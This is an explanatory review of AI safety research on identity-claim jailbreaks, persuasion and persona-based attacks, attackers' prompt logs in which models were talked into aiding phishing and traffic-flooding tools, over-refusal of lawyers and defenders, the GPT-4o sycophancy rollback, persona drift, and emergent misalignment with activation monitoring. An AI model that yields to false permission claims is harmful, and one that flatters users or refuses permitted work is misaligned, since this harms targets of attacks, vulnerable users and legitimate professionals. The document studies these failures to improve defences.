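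*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that imply it through dialect. The prompts asked models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to complete them 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. The failures nearly disappeared when the user wrote the instruction in African American English without stating an identity. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and conclude that safety-trained models react to explicit identity words.

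Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the drop in failures comes from removing the biography. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. In the rest, the model did something else, such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 of these evasions for the user who claimed to be Black, 116 for African American English, and 95 for standard English without a biography, so the dialect itself didn't reduce failures. The gap between users who claimed to be Black and those who claimed to be white is still evidence of unequal treatment.

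### The user as represented in a model's activations

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied how a model's impression of the user affects its refusals. The study used 100 deliberately inconspicuously worded requests, most of them harmful. When given no information about the user, Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model answered 39% of the requests.

The researchers first added statements in which users described themselves as curious, altruistic, selfish or criminal, among other things. Most of the bad traits made the model refuse more often. Of the good traits, only curiosity made it clearly more willing to answer. The statements also increased refusals of the few harmless requests in the set, so a long self-description may make this model more likely to refuse, whatever traits the user claims.

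They then changed the activations directly. To find a direction for "selfish", they gave the model questions about selfishness and recorded its activations with the answers "yes" and "no". The average difference between the two is a vector v, which they could add to or subtract from the activations h while the model processed a request:

h′ = h + v or h′ = h − v

Subtracting the "selfish" vector at layer 13 of 40 raised the share of answered requests from 39% to about 52%. Vectors built from statements about refusing or complying had much less effect. The researchers also used the model to describe its own activations in words, and found that some user traits led it to interpret dangerous requests more charitably.

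The model's internal representation of the user affected refusal more than the user's claims did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the increase is about 13 requests, and the researchers tried many traits and selected the layer with the highest success rate. They also counted any willingness to answer as an answer, and human raters agreed only moderately on which replies were harmful. Llama 2 is an old model, and the team ran only preliminary checks on one other.

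An activation monitor could still use this result by measuring whether a model represents its user as selfish or altruistic, and perhaps warning when that representation makes the model more permissive. But the monitor would measure the model's representation of the user, which will be wrong if the user has successfully deceived the model.

### Persuasion and authority

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton business school tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on chatbots. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to synthesise six regulated substances. For each of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for each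 combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

Persuasion raised the average rate of compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Two of the principles changed only who was asking:

| Principle | Control | Persuasive version | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A stranger asks a chemistry student | Marie Curie asks the student | 25% to 35% |
| Unity | A stranger asks a chemistry student | The student's sister asks | 23% to 45% |

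The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer an easier chemistry question first, which has little to do with the speaker's identity.

The matched controls make this stronger evidence than most research on jailbreaks. But in the authority test, the model plays a student who meets Marie Curie and nobody claims to be an expert, so the prompt tests how the model continues a story as much as whether it trusts a credential. The researchers also warn that the effects depend heavily on how they worded each principle. They chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the rates are weak evidence about refusals in general.

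In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), persuasion raised compliance by about 40 points. The smaller increase in 2026 may mean models have become more resistant, but the earlier study included an easier request, to insult the user.

### Claims of permission in attackers' prompt logs

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs from AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

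Talos found that most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many attackers claimed to own the target. Others described their work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find security flaws. One attacker wrote into the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim applied to every later session. Some also split an attack into harmless-looking parts, which doesn't depend on a claim of permission.

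In the clearest case, the model called a bulk-email plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up for the service emailing them. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to the service's former users, the model reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for files named after other companies.

In another case, someone who claimed to be testing a home network's defences got help building a tool for flooding servers with traffic. The model objected later, when the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

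Talos doesn't say how many requests succeeded, with or without a claim. The logs come from people who found AI useful enough to keep using it, so they probably overrepresent success. We also can't tell how often a claim changed the outcome, because we don't have the same requests without the claims. The email case is more convincing than most because the model changed its answer immediately after the claim.

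Models did not accept every claim. Some asked for the web address of a bug-bounty programme or a written agreement before testing a company's systems, though repeating "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to make them continue. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all rejected a bare claim to be their developer, saying they could not verify it. Models failed only after setting their own identity tests. The answers to such a test are no better evidence than the original claim if the model has no records to check them against.

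### Honest claims that lead to refusals

Claiming authority can also make a model refuse more often. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, with and without an introduction such as "I'm a defense lawyer". The introduction significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, almost never refused.

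The researchers then gave the models paragraphs from 200 Swiss criminal judgments and asked them to extract the key information. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma 4 E4B rarely refused, with or without the claim. In the earlier test, Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus had refused requests with the legal introductions more often than requests with an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

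The cause is unknown. The models may associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, or they may take a mention of legal work as a request for legal advice. Kucherenko and colleagues also cite a study by Campbell and colleagues in which stating explicit authorisation made models refuse cybersecurity defenders more often. These results show that claiming authority is an unreliable way for an honest professional to get help. They don't contradict the Talos logs, since the models and tasks differ.

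### Why a filter cannot check a nurse's claim

Models should not ignore who is asking. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a sedative needs a precise answer, but the same question from someone in despair may call for a different one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that whether a model answers a dangerous request should not depend on the user's attributes. That rule is reasonable for traits such as altruism, but too strict for a profession that gives someone a legitimate need for the information.

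Anyone can falsely claim to be a nurse. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the sedative and ten of them intend harm. If 300 of the other 990 say they are nurses, and only one of the ten does, then about 0.3% of the self-described nurses are dangerous, compared with 1% of everyone who asks, so the claim is useful evidence. But if the model starts giving full answers only to nurses, the other nine who intend harm have a reason to make the claim too. If they all do, ten of the 310 self-described nurses are dangerous, or 3.2%, and the claim becomes a reason for suspicion.

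Any guard model or probe can fail to distinguish a true claim about identity or authority from a false one, or a stranger's message from a sibling's identical one. Filters can also give such claims too much weight, as Llama Guard 4 did in the Bengali study when the user claimed to be a researcher.

An operator can still consider how much damage a false claim would do. Maximum drug doses are available in ordinary reference works, so answering someone who falsely claims to be a nurse adds little danger, though signs of distress should still change the reply. But a claim to own a named company's server shouldn't be enough to get a working attack on it. Refusing everyone can also do harm. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its own systems when its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence, which delayed the response.

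For the most dangerous requests, evidence of the user's identity or authority has to come from outside the conversation, such as from a hospital login or the company that owns the server. Even after reading the logs of several supposed bug-bounty hunters, Talos's analysts found it difficult to determine whether these users were working for a client or using the label to manipulate the model.

Reading the conversation more closely does help when other parts of it contradict the claim. Elsewhere, the email operator had said the addresses came from several unrelated audiences, including 20 million shoppers from another company. A monitor that compared those descriptions with the later claim about former users could have caught the lie without knowing who the operator was.

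## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The harm came from the model's tone, and it appeared in ordinary conversations about people's plans, doubts and quarrels. Users got bad answers without having to disguise their requests or claim a false identity.

### Five days in April

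OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

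OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

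Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear whether or not it is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

### How training came to reward agreement

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

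OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but a made-up example shows how an extra signal might change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.72 to 0.68.

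OpenAI's explanation is tentative. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, on May 2, named several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Neither account reports tests that removed the changes one at a time, so the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is an informed guess.

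Later research makes the guess plausible. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One agreed with the user, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and wanted to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages. The popular model had about the same effect as the agreeable one.

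This is also a problem for one of OpenAI's planned remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people want to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, a measure based on repeat use could reward flattery too. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users at first gave good ratings to the rare exchanges that undermined their ability to make decisions.

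### What OpenAI tested before the release

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the new version, using fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

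Expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, came closest to spotting the problem. Some said the update's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Judging one reply and judging three hundred

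The fault in the update was how often the model praised and agreed with users. Most flattering replies would pass any content rule. "That sounds like a brave decision" contains no insult, threat or dangerous instruction, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a very low score. For some users it is the right thing to say. An exchange classifier could compare the praise with the user's plan, but every chatbot sometimes overrates a plan, so one such reply would not show that the update was faulty.

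Suppose an update raises the share of a chatbot's replies that praise a bad plan from 3% to 12%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Of every 100 replies from the new version, 88 contain no such praise, and the old version would have produced about three of the other 12 anyway, so someone who reads a single reply can't tell which version wrote it.

In a sample of 300 replies, we would expect nine cases from the old version and 36 from the new one. If OpenAI investigated whenever it found 18 or more, it would raise a false alarm about the old version in less than 1% of samples and miss the new version in fewer than one in a thousand. Thirty replies would be too few, because the old version would produce two or more cases about 23% of the time and the new one would produce one or none about 11% of the time.

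Counting also works with a classifier too inaccurate to use as a filter. Suppose a language model grades the replies and catches 80% of the praise for bad plans, but wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| Invented example, 300 replies from each version | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that praise a bad plan | 9 | 36 |
| Replies that the grader flags | 22 | 42 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 33% | 69% |

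This grader would be wrong two times out of three as a filter on the old version, but it still shows a near doubling between versions. That comparison assumes the grader makes the same mistakes with both. If it confuses a warm tone with praise for the plan, it will flag a friendlier model more often even when the advice is no worse.

OpenAI's A/B test compared many replies from two versions of GPT-4o, but it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to raise. So a larger test would only have made the company more confident in the update.

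### Sycophancy scores since the incident

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of its next major model, includes sycophancy scores. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In a random sample of replies from early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

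The live results are more convincing than the fixed test because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and a model can learn to get good scores from a grader without becoming equally frank everywhere. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader judged the live replies. If it did, this concern would apply to them too. Both comparisons also use the latest GPT-4o. Without a score for the version OpenAI withdrew, we can't tell how clearly the test would have detected its sycophancy.

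OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer with touches such as "Good question". In the announcement, which a user quotes in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures. OpenAI had no check of this kind in April.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often its chatbot was sycophantic when giving advice. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted personal advice. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back.

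Relationship advice makes up only about 0.7% of all the conversations. If the rate of sycophancy in those conversations doubled from 25% to 50%, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which a general sample could easily miss.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations with pushback. To test them, it took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue from the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between the two models. It also acknowledges that its grader, another Claude model, may mislabel conversations.

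Outside researchers have found much higher rates with a different measure. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave eleven models real requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones. People endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer. The Reddit verdicts aren't always right, and endorsing someone's behaviour can be justified, so these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 9%.

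The Stanford team also ran an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the chatbot more. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. A filter that checks only the chatbot's reply can't detect these changes in the user.

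### Emotional over-reliance in tests and live samples

A related problem is a chatbot that encourages people to depend on it or to prefer it to other company. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance and introduced a test for it in October 2025. Later versions of the test simulate conversations in which an artificial user tries to get bad replies from the model, and a grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policy.

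OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.961 on this test, compared with 0.989 for its predecessor. This means 3.9% of its replies broke the policy, up from 1.1%. OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable here and reports no such increase in trials with real users. If a difference this large could be due to chance, the test is probably too small or too variable to detect moderate changes. The card has no section on sycophancy. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance.

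Thezvi's blog post *GPT 5.5* criticises OpenAI's measures of mental health and emotional reliance because they only track whether the model broke a policy. This is a fair objection for flattery, because a chatbot could agree with everything a user says for months without breaking a rule in any one reply.

OpenAI also estimates how common bad replies are in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. A grader then counted problems in 20 categories, which include emotional reliance but not sycophancy. After the release, they repeated the count on the new model's replies in real use.

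OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast that 10.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast, while the typical error across all the paper's forecasts was a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service. They also replayed only one reply per conversation, and dependence may build up over many replies, although early experiments with longer replays didn't improve the forecasts.

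The count after release detected the increase even though fewer than 0.1% of replies had the problem, but it needed a huge sample, drawn from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A sample of 300 replies, which was enough for the invented example, would probably have contained no cases.

These measurements use live traffic, but they count replies after users have received them and don't block any. OpenAI does monitor GPT-6 Astra while people use it, but that system looks for misaligned behaviour when the model works with software tools, which is a different problem from flattery in conversation. (Researchers can also look for a change of character in a model's activations.)

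### A failure of evaluation more than of filtering

The incident is arguably weak evidence about filters, because no filter was meant to detect flattery. According to OpenAI, its tests did not cover sycophancy, users in its trial favored it, and the company overruled testers who had noticed something odd. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the old model. A filter would have been a poor substitute, because blocking one reply in eight would have made ChatGPT tiresome to use, and the remaining replies would still have come from a model that tended to agree with users.

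Changing the model's instructions is a more practical stopgap. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, telling the model not to simply agree reduced replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. OpenAI made a similar fix on the Sunday night, though it later wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training.

The objection is weaker for the worst replies. Praising hunger to someone who describes an eating disorder is dangerous even if it happens rarely, and an exchange classifier could recognise it from the prompt and the reply. Such a filter could have protected some users between the release on Thursday and the end of the rollback on Tuesday.

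## Persona drift measured inside the model: the Assistant Axis

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering changed its character for all users at once. A chatbot's character can also change within one conversation, even though its weights stay the same.

Pretraining on all kinds of text lets a language model write as a pirate, a nurse or a ghost. Further training teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (January 2026) mapped the characters that three models can play and located the assistant among them. Their method gives a single number for how far a model has moved from its assistant character at any point in a conversation.

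### From 275 roles to one direction

The three models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write 275 roles, such as lawyer, teenager, bard and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so it gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers asked, for example, how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomatic character and a bitter one would answer differently. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they played the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't play it at all.

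For each role, they averaged the activations from the model's middle layer over every token of the remaining replies. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each question and leaves what the replies in that role have in common. The result is one long list of numbers per role, called a role vector.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions were enough to explain 70% of the differences among roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. When the models answered without a role, their average activations fell about 3% of the full range from the consultants'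 end.

Since a different model might not have the same first component, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

axis = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

An invented example with only two activations shows how the axis gives a reply a position. If the default assistant averages (6, 2) and the roles average (2, 5), the axis is (4, −3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.8, −0.6). A reply's position, or projection, is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching component of v. The assistant's average is at 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, and the roles' average is at −1.4. A reply with activations (5, 5) is at 1, roughly halfway between them.

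To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

The axis also affected two models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them describe their job more often as therapist or consultant, and less often as a religious calling. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on helpful people in the pretraining text.

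### Conversations that move a model away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects, with 100 conversations per subject. Three other models took turns playing the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The tested models stayed in the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

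The type of message also affected how far the models drifted. They stayed near the assistant end when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter draft. They moved away from it when users disclosed painful feelings, demanded to know what the model experiences, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

The researchers then tested how well a user's message predicts where the reply falls on the axis. They used a small text model to convert about 15,000 messages per chatbot into lists of numbers and fitted a regression to them. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, although earlier turns influence what the user writes.

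This finding weakens the case for reading activations, because an operator could estimate much of a chatbot's position on the axis from the user's messages alone. The text model had only 0.6 billion parameters and no access to the chatbot's activations. The part of the activations that the messages don't predict may still be valuable, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether it is linked to harm.

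*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that coding keeps a model in character indefinitely. The researchers copied a real coding session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model a few unrelated questions, such as which programming language it likes best. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might now answer "Python". A judge model scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

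The size of this effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the scoring with five judges on a larger set of sessions, the judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. Liking Python is also harmless.

The two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask models about themselves. Questions of that kind also caused drift in Lu's models. Ding's team also tried steering a model along one direction in its activations, but this did not restore its score. Changes in how a model talks and changes in its activations may not always occur together.

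### Why distance from the assistant is a weak sign of harm

The axis can warn of harm only if a model's position on it predicts what the model does next. Lu and colleagues gave models one of 275 roles and a harmless question, recorded their position, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance from the assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these figures shows that position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

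Even this probably overstates how well the axis would work on a single conversation, because the researchers averaged the rate of harmful answers over all 440 questions for each starting point. Averaging removes much of the randomness in individual replies.

The main problem is that distance from the assistant measures how unlike the assistant a character is, and many characters unlike the assistant are harmless. The roles "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Closeness to the assistant is more informative, because models that started near it very rarely gave harmful answers. A monitor could use the axis to decide which conversations need no further checks, but it would need another method to judge the rest. Lu and colleagues suggest the axis as a live measure of drift, but they did not set an alarm threshold or report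 miss and false-positive rates.

The researchers' strongest evidence that drift can hurt users comes from a few simulated conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen's position on the axis fell during the conversation, and it told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama drifted while talking to a user in distress and failed to recognise signs of suicidal thoughts. An exchange classifier might have caught these replies without reading any activations, but they didn't compare the axis with one.

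Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used a more specific contrast, comparing harmful characters with harmless ones rather than the assistant with every other character. For sycophancy, they compared five harmful characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, with five harmless ones, such as a critic and a sceptic. For deception, they compared characters such as a spin doctor with others such as a whistleblower. In each case, the first principal component cleanly separated the two groups.

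They then reduced each reply's activations to its positions on the first three components and trained probes on those three numbers. For most pairs of datasets, these probes did better on an unfamiliar dataset than probes trained on the full activations, but some did worse on new examples from the dataset they had trained on. A likely reason is that a probe with only three inputs is less able to learn the quirks of one dataset. The experiments cover only two small Llama models, and some test sets have as few as 22 examples.

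### Persona-based attacks and activation capping

Attackers can move a model away from its assistant character. In a persona-based attack, the prompt tells the model to play someone who would willingly help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of personas and harmful questions from an existing collection that covers 44 kinds of harm. The attacks drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions without a persona.

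The harmful questions stay the same, so the comparison shows how much a persona can change the models' own refusals. It doesn't test guard models. Some of the personas openly promote violence, so a guard model might catch these prompts more easily than it would catch a poem.

Activation capping is Lu and colleagues' defence against both attacks and unprompted drift. It prevents a model's position on the axis from falling below a fixed minimum:

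h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. If the position is 2 and τ is 5, the difference is −3, so the formula subtracts −3 times v. This adds three units in the assistant's direction and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the difference is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

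The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at roughly the assistant's average position, so it probably adjusts many ordinary replies as well as drifted ones.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona-based attacks by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. In the simulated conversations, the capped models also stopped encouraging delusions and gently suggested that isolated users talk to other people.

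After a 60% reduction from a starting rate of 65% to 89%, about 26% to 35% of the attacks would still work. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and the floor by comparing results on the same tests, which would make the final figures somewhat optimistic. None of the four capability tests covers fiction or role-play, the uses that a floor on assistant-like behaviour seems most likely to damage.

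The method needs access to a model's activations, so a company with only API access to a model can't add it. Lu and colleagues report capping results for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma. All three are open models, and none was among the most capable of its time. Llama and Gemma had no reasoning training, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode.

One conversation in the Assistant Axis paper suggests that ordinary questions can also bring a model back to its assistant persona. Qwen, prompted to play a broker of inside information, answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for practical advice on researching shares, and Qwen's position on the axis gradually returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, even without capping.

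### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Training can change a model's character more permanently. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

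To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. They then added the 1,000 best candidates to GPT-4o's activations one at a time, and found ten that stood out for their effect on its behaviour.

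The strongest feature responds to text in which morally dubious characters speak, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, while subtracting it reduced such answers in the models trained on bad data. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate these characters from its pretraining text. Training on bad advice would then strengthen a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

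*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

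Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona feature as an early warning. They trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and asked each one 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment. The feature was clearly more active with only 5% bad examples, even though the models gave no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

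A developer could treat the signal at 5% as a reason to inspect the training data, but it might be a false alarm about the model itself, because the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems is better evidence that the feature can give early warning. It also gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the feature was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

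The damage was easy to repair in this case, since training GPT-4o on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers. But Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a version of the model from just before the bad training. A developer who suspects an unknown problem has neither advantage.

Interfering with a persona direction during training can also backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. In one, they removed a persona direction from the activations throughout training, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. In the other, which updated all the model's weights, they pushed the activations away from the persona, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 51%. The weights may have adjusted during training to offset the push, which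 made the model more misaligned once the push stopped.

### Tests of persona monitoring during training

Repeatedly checking a model's behaviour during training is expensive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations could show when a check is needed. In four open models, the researchers measured directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its activations had moved along each direction.

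A small classifier used the seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers tested it on 468 saved versions of the models, 217 of which had actual rates above 6%.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
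| Overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The single "evil" direction caught nearly all the dangerous versions but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven qualities of style and manner, including formality, humour and warmth, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous versions. So the signs of misalignment in these models were not mainly changes in style.

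Another experiment trained the models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers also moved the models considerably, 72% as much as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still distinguished the two well, missing 6.2% of the dangerous versions and flagging 0.9% of the safe ones, because it used the pattern across all seven traits as well as the total distance.

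The alarm went off before the misaligned behaviour in only four of 24 dangerous training runs. In 16 it went off at the same check as the behaviour, and in four it went off afterwards. It is therefore most useful as a low-effort way to decide when to run a full test.

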